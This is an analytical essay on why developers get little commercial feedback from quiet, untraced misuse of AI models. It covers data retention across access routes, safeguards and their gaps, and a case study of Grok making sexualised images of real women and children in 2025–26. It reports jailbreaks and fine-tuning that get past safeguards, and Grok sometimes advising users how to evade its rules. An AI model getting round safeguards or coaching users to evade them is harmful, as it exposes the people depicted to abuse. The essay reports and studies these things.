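# Why quiet misuse of AI models by determined attackers produces little market feedback

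## Who can see that an AI model was misused

Large AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The company that trains a model is its developer, and it usually also runs the model for customers, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI do. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. It does not include accidents or damage that a model does by acting on its own. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, blocks or detects misuse.

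A visible failure is one that people can connect to a product, as when a user gets a chatbot to say something shocking and posts a screenshot. Quiet misuse happens in private. If someone uses the same model to help break into a company, the effects of the break-in do not show which model the attacker used, or that the attacker used one at all. The question is whether this difference steers developers' spending on safeguards toward visible failures and away from the more serious harm that quiet misuse can do.

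How much anyone can see of the misuse depends first on how the person accessed the model, because each means of access leaves different records with different parties.

### Four routes to a model, and the records they leave

Most people use AI models through a chat app, and the developer stores their conversations under their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, chats stay saved until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic also removes a deleted Claude conversation within 30 days. But if its automated systems have flagged the conversation as a breach of its usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according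 to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* A developer investigating a chat-app user therefore has a good deal of evidence, even if the name on the account is false.

Businesses and programmers more often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. The software gets access with an API key, a secret code, and the developer bills the use to the key's owner. The developer's records are tied to that owner. If the owner is a firm with a thousand customers of its own, the developer sees the firm, and if the key is stolen, the records lead to the victim. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, answers and the output of its automated checks. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days by default, unless it needs them to enforce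 its usage policy. But according to its newer *API and data retention*, it keeps no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models.

Some API customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the developer stores none of their prompts or answers after returning the response. Firms that handle health records or confidential business plans have good reasons to want it. OpenAI requires customers to apply for it and makes those it approves responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Developers still keep some data under these arrangements. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may hold a flagged conversation for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It may also withdraw the arrangement for particular models from a particular customer, with written notice,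 where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Developers have tried to regain some of the visibility they gave up. In June 2026 Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that its systems can detect state-sponsored espionage and data extortion only by looking across many requests together. Business customers objected, and Anthropic relaxed the requirement, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports. The 30-day rule remains the default, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company offers eligible customers zero retention for their own internal applications until it finishes a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

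OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar approach. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests, and OpenAI staff receive the category and severity of the suspected misuse without the underlying text. A developer in that position may learn that a customer is probably misusing the model but be unable to see how unless the customer chooses to share the conversation.

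The third route is through a cloud company that resells access to other companies' models, as Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does with its Bedrock service. Under the older arrangement described by InfoQ (2026), prompts to Claude stayed inside AWS and its developer, Anthropic, never saw them. This guarantee helped Bedrock get through its customers' legal and security reviews. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the data was briefly set to leave AWS, but that has since changed. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. AWS does not share the content with Anthropic. For an earlier model such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS stores nothing, whatever settings the customer chooses, so neither AWS nor Anthropic has a copy of what the user typed.

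How records of a model's use are kept varies by model and by reseller. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that for most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automated check has flagged, for up to 30 days. An earlier edition of that document allowed AWS to share statistics from those checks with the developers, but not prompts or answers. Customers who buy Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service are subject to Anthropic's own data rules, because Anthropic handles the data there. Attackers who send the same prompts to the same model through different resellers can therefore leave records with different companies, or with none.

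The fourth route involves no service provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run it on their own machine, where nobody else logs what they do with it. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. It describes open-weight image generators, modified by their users, as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Researchers are working on ways to mark a model's files so that its origin can later be recognised, but such a mark helps only after somebody obtains the model or its output and checks for it.

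### What developers put in the way

Refusal training happens before anyone uses the model. In one common method, human evaluators rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model on those ratings. Developers also write attacks and train the model to refuse them. The training stays with the model however people access it, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it out. Bengio and colleagues cite research that used fewer than 100 examples to undo even protections designed to withstand retraining. Refusal training also doesn't create a report when the model refuses a request, so only the user necessarily knows about the refusal.

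A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. This is difficult, especially in computer security, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic, explaining the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, sorts security work into four groups. The classifiers aim to block requests to write malware and similar requests outright. For now they also block authorised break-in testing, because only the tester's identity and permission separate it from a crime. They often allow scanning of public systems, and should nearly always allow ordinary repair of faulty code. Anthropic also adds what it calls a safety margin, so a request near the border has to look clearly safe to pass. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which blocks more honest users. Those users notice and can complain, but when the classifier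 prevents an attack, no one comes forward to defend it.

Account checks are meant to establish who the customer is. As early as May 2025, Anthropic was lifting some classifier restrictions for users its staff had vetted by hand. The staff considered whether the user's organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its own systems. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access. Applicants identify themselves and their organisation and describe their work, and individuals can get only the tier for defensive work. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Daybreak, in which it considers identity, risk and intended use. These checks link the riskiest uses to a verified name, but they do much less to stop somebody who has taken over a verified customer's account.

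In after-the-fact monitoring, people and software review past usage. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigations that begin with a lead from the company's own detection tools or from outside partners. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts, pass their findings to the people who maintain the classifiers, and share findings with governments or the public "when relevant", which leaves the choice with Anthropic. The retention rules above limit monitoring more than any other safeguard, because investigators cannot review text that nobody kept. The developer is also more likely to learn something new about how people misuse its model from monitoring than from any other safeguard.

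Developers combine these measures because each one has gaps. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks work only for a single request or a narrow topic. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests in a field, so it worries developers far more. None of the measures reliably stops a patient attacker. Bengio and colleagues report test results, supplied by developers, for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Inputs written to get around the safeguards succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries, though the rate had been falling slightly. A successful jailbreak leaves no visible sign outside the conversation, and a person who finds one and plans to use it for a crime has every reason to keep it secret.

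### From a harm to a changed safeguard

For a harm to lead, by way of the public, to a better safeguard, five links have to hold:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone establishes that an AI model played a part in it.
3. Someone identifies the model.
4. The public learns of it.
5. The developer bears a cost and changes a safeguard.

The last link has two parts, the developer's market loss and its response. A developer may lose customers and change nothing, or it may strengthen a safeguard that no customer complained about. Market feedback is a loss of customers, revenue, contracts, valuation or reputation that results from a failure. A new law or its own sense of responsibility can lead a developer to change without any such loss.

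The second and third links together are model attribution, which means establishing which AI model somebody used in a harmful act. Actor attribution means establishing who committed the act. Either can succeed without the other. A company may learn that a particular criminal gang robbed it and never hear that the gang used a model. A developer may be certain that one of its accounts used its model to write malicious code but not know who was using the account. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that when an AI agent, a system that acts online on a user's behalf, causes harm, investigators need to find out both which system caused it and on whose authority it was acting. The evidence for model and actor attribution usually starts out in separate places, because the victim sees the damage but not the prompts, and the developer may never learn of the damage even if it kept the prompts.

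The five links can be completed quickly, as in a hypothetical case where a man asks a chatbot to improve his cover letter, it insults him, and he posts a screenshot. He has noticed the harm himself, which is the first link. The screenshot shows that a chatbot was involved and usually which one, which completes the second and third, and a few thousand shares complete the fourth. The developer may then apologise and retrain the model, or wait for people to lose interest, in which case the chain stops at the fifth link. The chain can stop earlier if the chatbot belongs to an online shop that rents its model from a developer, because the screenshot carries the shop's name and the developer may never be mentioned. The screenshot might also be fake, though the developer may be able to compare it with the saved chat.

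Suppose an intruder uses a model to write a deceptive message to an employee, gets into the company's mail system and copies the directors' correspondence. The company may never notice, because the mail is still there. If it does notice, its technicians will want to shut the intruder out and find out what he took. They can do both without asking whether he used a model to write the message, and it may be hard to tell from the message itself.

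If someone investigates, the evidence they can find depends on how the intruder accessed the model. If he used a chat app, the developer may still have the conversation, but it has to know which of its many users to look at. If he used a stolen API key, the records lead to the key's owner, who is also a victim. If he used Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, AWS would have stored no prompts, and if he downloaded a model, the only record would be on his own machine. A company that discovers the intrusion after three months will no longer find it in OpenAI's ordinary API logs.

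The developer can also discover the same theft. Its monitoring flags an account, and an investigator reads the conversation and concludes that the user is stealing somebody's mail. The developer then knows which model the thief used before the victim knows about the theft. It can ban the account and adjust a classifier within days. It can also warn the victim or publish a report on the case, but if it does neither, the public has nothing to react to.

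## Why an untraced harm puts little commercial pressure on a developer

If the developer that spotted the mail thief says nothing, its sales carry on as before, however much the theft costs the victim. The argument that this leads developers to neglect quiet misuse has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can trace skilled, private misuse to a particular model far less often than they can trace a visible failure.
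2. A failure costs a developer customers, revenue or reputation only when people trace it to that developer's model.
3. No other pressure, such as lawsuits, insurance or the developer's own conscience, makes up the difference.
4. Therefore developers spend more on preventing visible failures, and less on preventing quiet misuse, than the harm from each would justify.

The conclusion is about spending relative to harm, so it can hold even for a developer that spends a great deal on stopping criminals, if the harm would justify spending more. The first premise follows mostly from the fact that prompts and damage end up with different parties. The second is true almost by definition, with one exception. The third is the easiest to doubt.

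### The argument in numbers

Market feedback depends on the first four of the five links between a harm and a better safeguard, and on what the failure then costs. That gives a formula for a developer's loss in a year:

Expected commercial loss = incidents × chance that someone notices × chance that someone identifies the model × chance that the case becomes public × cost per public case

Each chance assumes the previous step has happened. The example below applies the formula to a single developer. Its numbers are invented and only illustrate the mechanism.

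| | Shocking screenshots | Quiet intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 1,000 | 20 |
| Chance that someone notices | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that someone identifies the model | 100% | 5% |
| Chance that the case becomes public | 2% | 50% |
| Cost to the developer per public case | $1 million | $10 million |
| Expected commercial loss | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| Harm to society | $1 million | $100 million |

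The intrusions do a hundred times as much harm as the screenshots but cost the developer an eighth as much. Suppose a $5 million fix would halve either problem. Halving the screenshots would save the developer $10 million, for a net gain of $5 million. Halving the intrusions would save it $1.25 million, for a net loss of $3.75 million, even though that fix would prevent $50 million of harm to society and the screenshot fix would prevent only $500,000. The developer can lose much more from the screenshots than the harm they do because much of its loss is business that moves to a rival.

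The developer also gets far more practice with viral screenshots than with intrusions. Twenty screenshots go viral every year, while an intrusion is publicly linked to the model about once in four years. A manager who bases next year's budget on last year's complaints will usually see no complaints about intrusions.

The intrusion fix starts to pay for itself when the chance of identifying the model reaches 20%, because the expected loss is then $10 million and half of that covers the cost. The chance that people notice an intrusion and the chance that an identified case becomes public are both 50%, so raising both to 100% would only just bring the loss to the same $10 million. In this example, better model attribution alone could make the fix worthwhile, but better publicity alone could not.

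### Why a developer might prefer not to look

The developer is often the party best placed to raise that 5% chance of identification, because it may hold the prompts. But investigating produces bad news about its own product. Suppose a monitoring team raises the chance of identification to 50% and also halves the number of intrusions. If the other chances stay the same, society is $50 million better off, but the developer's expected loss rises by $10 million, from $2.5 million to $12.5 million, not counting the cost of the team.

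The developer could monitor conversations and publish nothing. Outsiders would identify the model no more often than before, and the halved intrusions would cost the developer only $1.25 million. This is better financially but risky, because employees leak, courts can demand records, and a company that has read the conversations can no longer claim it didn't know about the misuse.

A version of this problem arises before release, during red teaming, when developers have people attack their own models to find weaknesses. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, developers have good reason to look hard for dangerous answers that they can train away, since this spares them bad press. They have much less reason to find out how far a determined hacker could get with the model if they can't prevent it. They would then have to admit that they were knowingly releasing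 a hacking tool, so it would be better for them "to not find out in the first place".

Lawsuits may make this worse. Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan calls tort law, under which victims sue for damages, "actively perverse" in certain respects and concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to investigate.

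None of this proves that developers avoid looking for misuse. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic publishes cases in which its own models were misused. A developer that sells itself as careful may lose little from a case it reveals, and may even gain. In the formula, the cost per public case would then depend on who revealed it.

### What companies do with news of a break-in

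Nobody has the data to test that idea on AI developers, few of which have had publicly traded shares for long. The nearest evidence comes from companies hit by ordinary hacking. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne on whether companies hide the worst attacks from their investors.

The researchers collected 276 attacks on 156 companies listed in the United States between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases the company announced the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time. In 47 cases the company knew about the attack for at least two days and said nothing before someone else discovered it. Outsiders discovered the remaining 86, which the companies treated as too small to matter. For each case the researchers compared the company's share price with the wider market, starting the day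 before investors learned of the attack.

| Change in share price relative to the market | Company announced the attack | Company withheld it and outsiders found it |
|---|---|---|
| Three trading days after the news | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| About a month after the news | −0.72% | −3.56% |

The three-day fall after an announcement was too small to distinguish from zero, but both falls after a discovery were statistically significant. An earlier draft by Amir and Levi, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?*, put the fall for withheld attacks at about 2.6%, so the size depends somewhat on the version of the analysis, though the direction did not change.

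The larger fall could mean that the hidden attacks were worse, or that investors punished the company for hiding them. Two other measures suggest the hidden attacks were worse, though both differences are statistically weak. On a ten-point severity index, the withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and the announced ones 4.32. The companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for announced ones, but only 32 companies across the two groups gave an estimate. When the researchers used differences between state disclosure laws to separate the two explanations, they found no sign that withholding in itself lowered the share price. It is therefore doubtful that investors reliably punish companies for withholding attacks.

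Amir, Levi and Livne also estimated how likely investors must think an attack is before managers disclose it. Investors who suspect a hidden attack already discount the shares by the probability they give it times the damage they would expect. A manager gains from silence if the real damage is worse than that discount. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the worst loss a manager will disclose, that worst loss is twice the average, or 1.44% over a month. Dividing it by the 3.56% fall for withheld attacks gives 40%, so managers tend to announce an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. Without the assumption of an even spread, the estimate could be as low as 20%.

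The study cannot cover attacks that companies hid and nobody found, and it examines the victims of hacking, whereas an AI developer is more like the maker of a tool the hacker used. It is still relevant to two factors in the formula. Companies with the most serious attacks were the most likely to withhold news of them, so the chance that a case becomes public may fall as the harm rises. Companies followed by fewer financial analysts also withheld more often, which fits the idea that bad news comes out when someone is watching for it.

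It also shows how undisclosed attacks can mislead the market. Earlier researchers had looked mainly at attacks that companies announced and concluded that cyber-attacks cost companies little. Customers and investors could make the same mistake about AI misuse if they learn about it mainly from the cases that developers choose to publish.

A company can make lasting changes after even a small fall in its share price. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun found that the market reacted only briefly when companies disclosed their first hack, but that the effects on their policies lasted up to five years. This is some evidence against judging the pressure on a company by its share price alone.

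### When the damage is bigger than the company

The last factor in the formula, the cost per public case, has an upper limit because a bankrupt company can't lose any more, even if it has done far more damage than it can pay for. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "judgment proofness" and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, as a comparison. Victims bear the damage the company can't pay for, and the company has no financial reason to take further precautions.

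Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, used Anthropic as an example and took it to be worth $800 billion. If an attacker used its model to do $5 trillion of damage, the company would be insolvent long before it had paid in full, so Ball saw "little incentive" for it to avoid such harms at a real cost today. Baker (2026) quotes Ball in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, replies that the incentive is large but too small, and calculates the shortfall.

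Baker assumes that a company worth $800 billion would in practice collapse under claims of about $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill. If the $5 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. The other $460 million of benefit goes to people who don't decide how much the company spends.

Baker's second model accounts for the fact that the first dollars of safety spending usually achieve more than later ones. In this model, the company would choose to spend $13.3 million, which cuts its own expected loss to $8.7 million. It would have to spend $35.2 million to cut society's expected loss to the same level. Baker says the risk to society is still $122 million when the company spends $13.3 million, but that figure seems to include the company's spending. By the model's proportions, the remaining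 expected harm is about $109 million.

The limit rises with the company's value. Khomyn, in *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*, reports an expected valuation of up to $2 trillion. If Baker's rule of a half still holds, the company could lose $1 trillion, and preventing the same disaster would be worth $100 million to it. That is two and a half times the earlier figure and a fifth of what prevention is worth to society.

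Bankruptcy and poor attribution distort spending at different scales. The bankruptcy limit does not affect the $10 million cases in the worked example, where the problem is that people rarely identify the AI model. Governments would investigate a $5 trillion attack intensively, and the chance of identification could be much higher than 5%. If it were still 5%, the two effects would multiply, and the company's expected loss in Baker's first model would fall from $40 million to $2 million.

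### Whether anything else makes up the difference

Lawsuits could put commercial pressure on a developer, but a victim has to know whom to sue. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that many developers say too little about their safety measures and testing for courts to establish liability easily. The liability rules are also unsettled. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, an American legal category in which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show which company's model the attacker used.

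A proposal published in Lawfare is meant to address the bankruptcy limit by having the leading AI companies share damages that one of them could not pay. This would give each company a reason to care about the others' safeguards. The proposal also depends on someone first tracing the catastrophe to a model.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers could reward good safeguards with lower premiums. At present they are mostly backing away. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that a body that writes standard policies for the industry released a template in 2026 that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. The start-ups trying to fill the gap are tiny relative to the task. Anthropic conceded in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that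 it may be unable to insure itself adequately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

That filing also contains the exception to the second premise. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and, with it, Anthropic's own business. If that happens, a developer can lose money over an attack that nobody has traced to its model, as long as people know the attacker used AI.

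Suppose, in the worked example, that people can tell the attacker used some AI model, but not which one, in another 30% of the intrusions they notice. Half of these cases become public, each costs the industry $10 million, and five developers share the cost equally. That adds $3 million to the developer's expected loss from its own model's intrusions. The $5 million fix would now save it $2.75 million, more than before but still less than the fix costs. Its four rivals would save $6 million between them without paying anything. Khomyn describes AI safety as a public good because each developer likewise bears only a fraction of the cost of failure but keeps the rewards of moving fast.

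Investors read about both kinds of failure. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* describes another listing document, which connects exploitative images made with xAI's chatbot Grok to possible "user or advertiser backlash". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's filing covers weapons and cyberattacks, and acknowledges that the company checks customers more effectively through some access routes than others. But while investors can see advertisers leave, they have no comparable way to see how many intruders used Claude last year.

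The remaining pressures are law and developers' own convictions. Developers have built some safeguards against biological and cyber misuse without waiting for a public disaster, and lost sales cannot explain those safeguards. The third premise is therefore false if it means that developers face no other pressure. Those other pressures may still be weaker than the missing commercial pressure.

### If one safeguard stops both kinds of failure

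The worked example treats the two fixes as separate purchases, but some safeguards address both problems. Suppose the screenshot fix also prevents 20% of the intrusions. It then prevents $20 million of harm to society, even though the developer bought it for other reasons. The remaining intrusions still do $80 million of harm, and the developer has less reason to buy the dedicated fix because it would prevent fewer intrusions. The chance of identification at which the dedicated fix pays for itself rises from 20% to 25%.

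The overlap helps more when the intrusion fix also prevents screenshots. If it prevented about 19% of them, the savings would cover the rest of its cost, and the developer would pay for it even if tracing did not improve. This is a serious objection to the argument, because such a small overlap would be enough.

Whether real safeguards overlap that much depends on the safeguard. Better refusal training could plausibly help with both, since it makes the model better at recognising requests it should turn down. Neither identity checks on security researchers nor a system that looks for espionage across thousands of requests would help the man whose chatbot insulted him. A stricter classifier also costs the developer revenue when it wrongly blocks security staff and they take their business elsewhere.

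### How much harm the model adds

The example attributes the whole $100 million of harm to the model, but some of those intruders would have got in anyway with ordinary hacking tools or a rival's model. The relevant measure is uplift, the extra harm an attacker can do with this model compared with the other tools available. If the model accounts for only 5% of the harm, a $5 million fix that halves the intrusions involving it prevents $2.5 million of harm, and the developer is right not to make it. For society, the fix is worth its cost only when the model accounts for more than 10% of the harm.

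There are reasonable grounds to think that AI models often add little to what attackers can already do. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that information about dangerous pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts of an attack are getting the materials, growing the organism and spreading it. It also cites an assessment of open-weight models that found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial added risk from intimate images made without the subject's consent. If those findings are right, a market that reacted to the images and ignored the hacking would have responded roughly in proportion to the added risk. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that AI risks in general are usually more like old risks, and easier to remedy, than people admit.

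The assessment of hacking is old, though, and models have improved a great deal since. In September 2026 Anthropic said that lone individuals could now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to WDBO. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its models as powerful, so its statement alone doesn't show how much they help attackers, and the older assessment doesn't show this for current models either.

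Market feedback does not measure uplift, even if uplift is low. The developer's expected loss from intrusions is $2.5 million whether the model contributed almost nothing or made every intrusion possible, because the formula does not include uplift. A developer guided by its commercial losses would therefore ignore harmless and disastrous misuse alike. If ignoring misuse turned out to be right, that would be luck, and the developer would get no commercial warning when uplift rose.

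### Defences outside the model

Spending on the model may also be misdirected. A deceptive email that leads an employee to a fake login page can look exactly like a legitimate one, and the harm is in the page, which the model has no access to. AI as Normal Technology concludes that a model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write emails at all, and that email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that managing misuse will depend on companies, and eventually individuals, widely adopting defensive AI, and worries that central oversight of models would slow this adoption.

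Protecting potential victims can cost less than having the developer fix the problem. Suppose the twenty intrusions fall at random among 10,000 companies. A defence that halves each company's risk for less than $500 costs less in total than the developer's $5 million fix, and it also works against attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Each company would gain $5,000 from it on average, so it has a reason to buy. The market already seems to be responding this way. Hindustan Times reports that fear of AI-assisted hacking has helped shares of the security firm CrowdStrike more than double in six months. Harm that nobody traces to a model can still create strong demand for protection, but the money goes to security firms.

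This shifts the burden from developers to everyone else, which AI as Normal Technology counts as a drawback. The essay holds that developers have a moral duty to bear part of it, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but finds no legal means of making them. It also still expects developers to monitor how their models are used. Analysts who can study hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps the attack that followed, have a much easier task than a model judging a single email. Stout likewise thinks it worth considering that providers watch for unusual patterns of use and check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities. People defending their own networks never see the prompts, so the developer has to do this monitoring even if most protection belongs outside the model.

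## Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025–26: a failure anyone could see

In the winter of 2025–26, people on the social network X began using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs. xAI owned X at the time and had given Grok an account there. A user could write a request under somebody's photograph, and Grok would post the altered picture as a reply, so anyone could see both the prompt and the result.

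### From Christmas to the first week of January

Just before Christmas, xAI added a button that let users edit any image on the platform, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users had been getting Grok to remove women's clothes from photographs since at least May 2025. The rush to do this began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

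That night Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos*). Futurism found pictures that placed other real women in scenes of sexual abuse, injury and kidnapping, and some of the pictures showed children. By early March Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material.

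The images seriously harmed the people in them. The worked example put the harm from a thousand shocking screenshots at $1 million, a figure that would be indefensibly low here. Visible failures can also be grave, so a developer that concentrates on them isn't necessarily wasting its effort.

The first four links between a harm and a better safeguard were in place within days. The women saw the pictures in their own notifications. It was clear which model had made them, because Grok posted them under its own name, next to the request, on a site its developer owned. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that "lapses in safeguards" were to blame and that a fix was urgent. A chatbot wrote that post, so it may not have been a considered admission by the company.

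### Counting the images

Grok posted its images publicly, so outsiders could easily identify the model and count its output. Conger and colleagues obtained a total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. The reporters used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, and they checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

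The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. Scaled up to 4.6 million images, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. The Center's total is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither method could establish whether the people shown had consented.

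Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people), made a third count by following Grok's account for 24 hours in early January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day. The newspaper's estimate works out at 200,000 a day and the Center's at about 270,000, so the three are similar in scale despite their different definitions.

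### What xAI restricted, and what still got through

The story reached the international press by 2 January, when French ministers also reported Grok's output to prosecutors. The table counts days from then.

| Date | Days | Restriction | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 6 | Only paying users can request images from Grok's X account | Paying users could carry on, and X's edit button, the Grok app and the website stayed open to all |
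| 14 January | 12 | Grok's X account refuses to show real people in revealing clothing; xAI also announces blocks wherever such images are illegal | Get pictures in leotards and one-piece swimsuits from the X account |
| 19 March | 76 | Only paying users can make images in the app and on the website | Pay |
| By 14 October | Up to 285 | People in the UK cannot view, make or share pornographic images with the Grok service | Users elsewhere were unaffected |

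The first two restrictions had an effect. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell sharply after 8 January and that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis after the second restriction. But on 22 January they reported that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

Later tests were worse for xAI. In early February Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented, and it still produced sexualised images. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* describes that test and one by investigators for Virginia's attorney general, who found that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes advised users how to get round them. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material remained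 on the platform. X was also slow to remove what Grok had posted. *Два штата США подали в суд на SpaceX из-за сексуализированных дипфейков* (2026), a Russian report on the later lawsuits, cites the Center's finding that almost 30% of the images of children it identified were still accessible a week later.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives a more favourable account. It says that in January, after it contacted xAI, the company blocked people from using the separate Grok service to make or view images of real people in revealing clothing. This and the newspaper's finding could both be true if the sexual content in the app showed invented people, or if the block applied only in some countries. However, Ofcom does not describe any test of the block, and the Reuters result suggests that Grok's restrictions did not work reliably.

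The difference between X and the private app matters because xAI ran the same chatbot on both during the same weeks. On X, where everybody could see the pictures, xAI introduced two restrictions within 12 days. The private app produced worse material. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, recovered 800 items from it and found that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity. Yet reporters could still make sexual content there after xAI had tightened the rules on X. This fits the idea that developers first fix what the public can see, though there was also a good reason to start with X, since posting a picture of someone where all her acquaintances can see it does additional harm.

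The law was also weaker on private use. Ofcom could investigate X under the Online Safety Act, but gaps in the Act's coverage of chatbots prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service. It had to negotiate changes there instead.

### Governments and courts

Officials acted quickly at first. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on 16 January. California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission had announced one by the end of the month. The blocks were short, lasting five days in the Philippines, twelve in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia.

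Regulators took much longer to decide. In June Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken privacy law and rejected their argument that the users who typed the prompts were solely responsible, according to Mondaq's *Who Is Responsible When AI Is Misused?* Ofcom said in October that it would now decide whether X had complied with its duties. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the European Commission's case was still open in early December. X did receive a €120 million fine in Europe that winter, but Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) dates it to the beginning of December 2025, before the images.

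Vergnolle also shows that the rules had done little beforehand. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. X had filed three reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

While gathering evidence, Ofcom also discovered that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proof of age. This problem was unrelated to Grok, and X fixed it. Attention to a visible failure can therefore lead officials to other failures.

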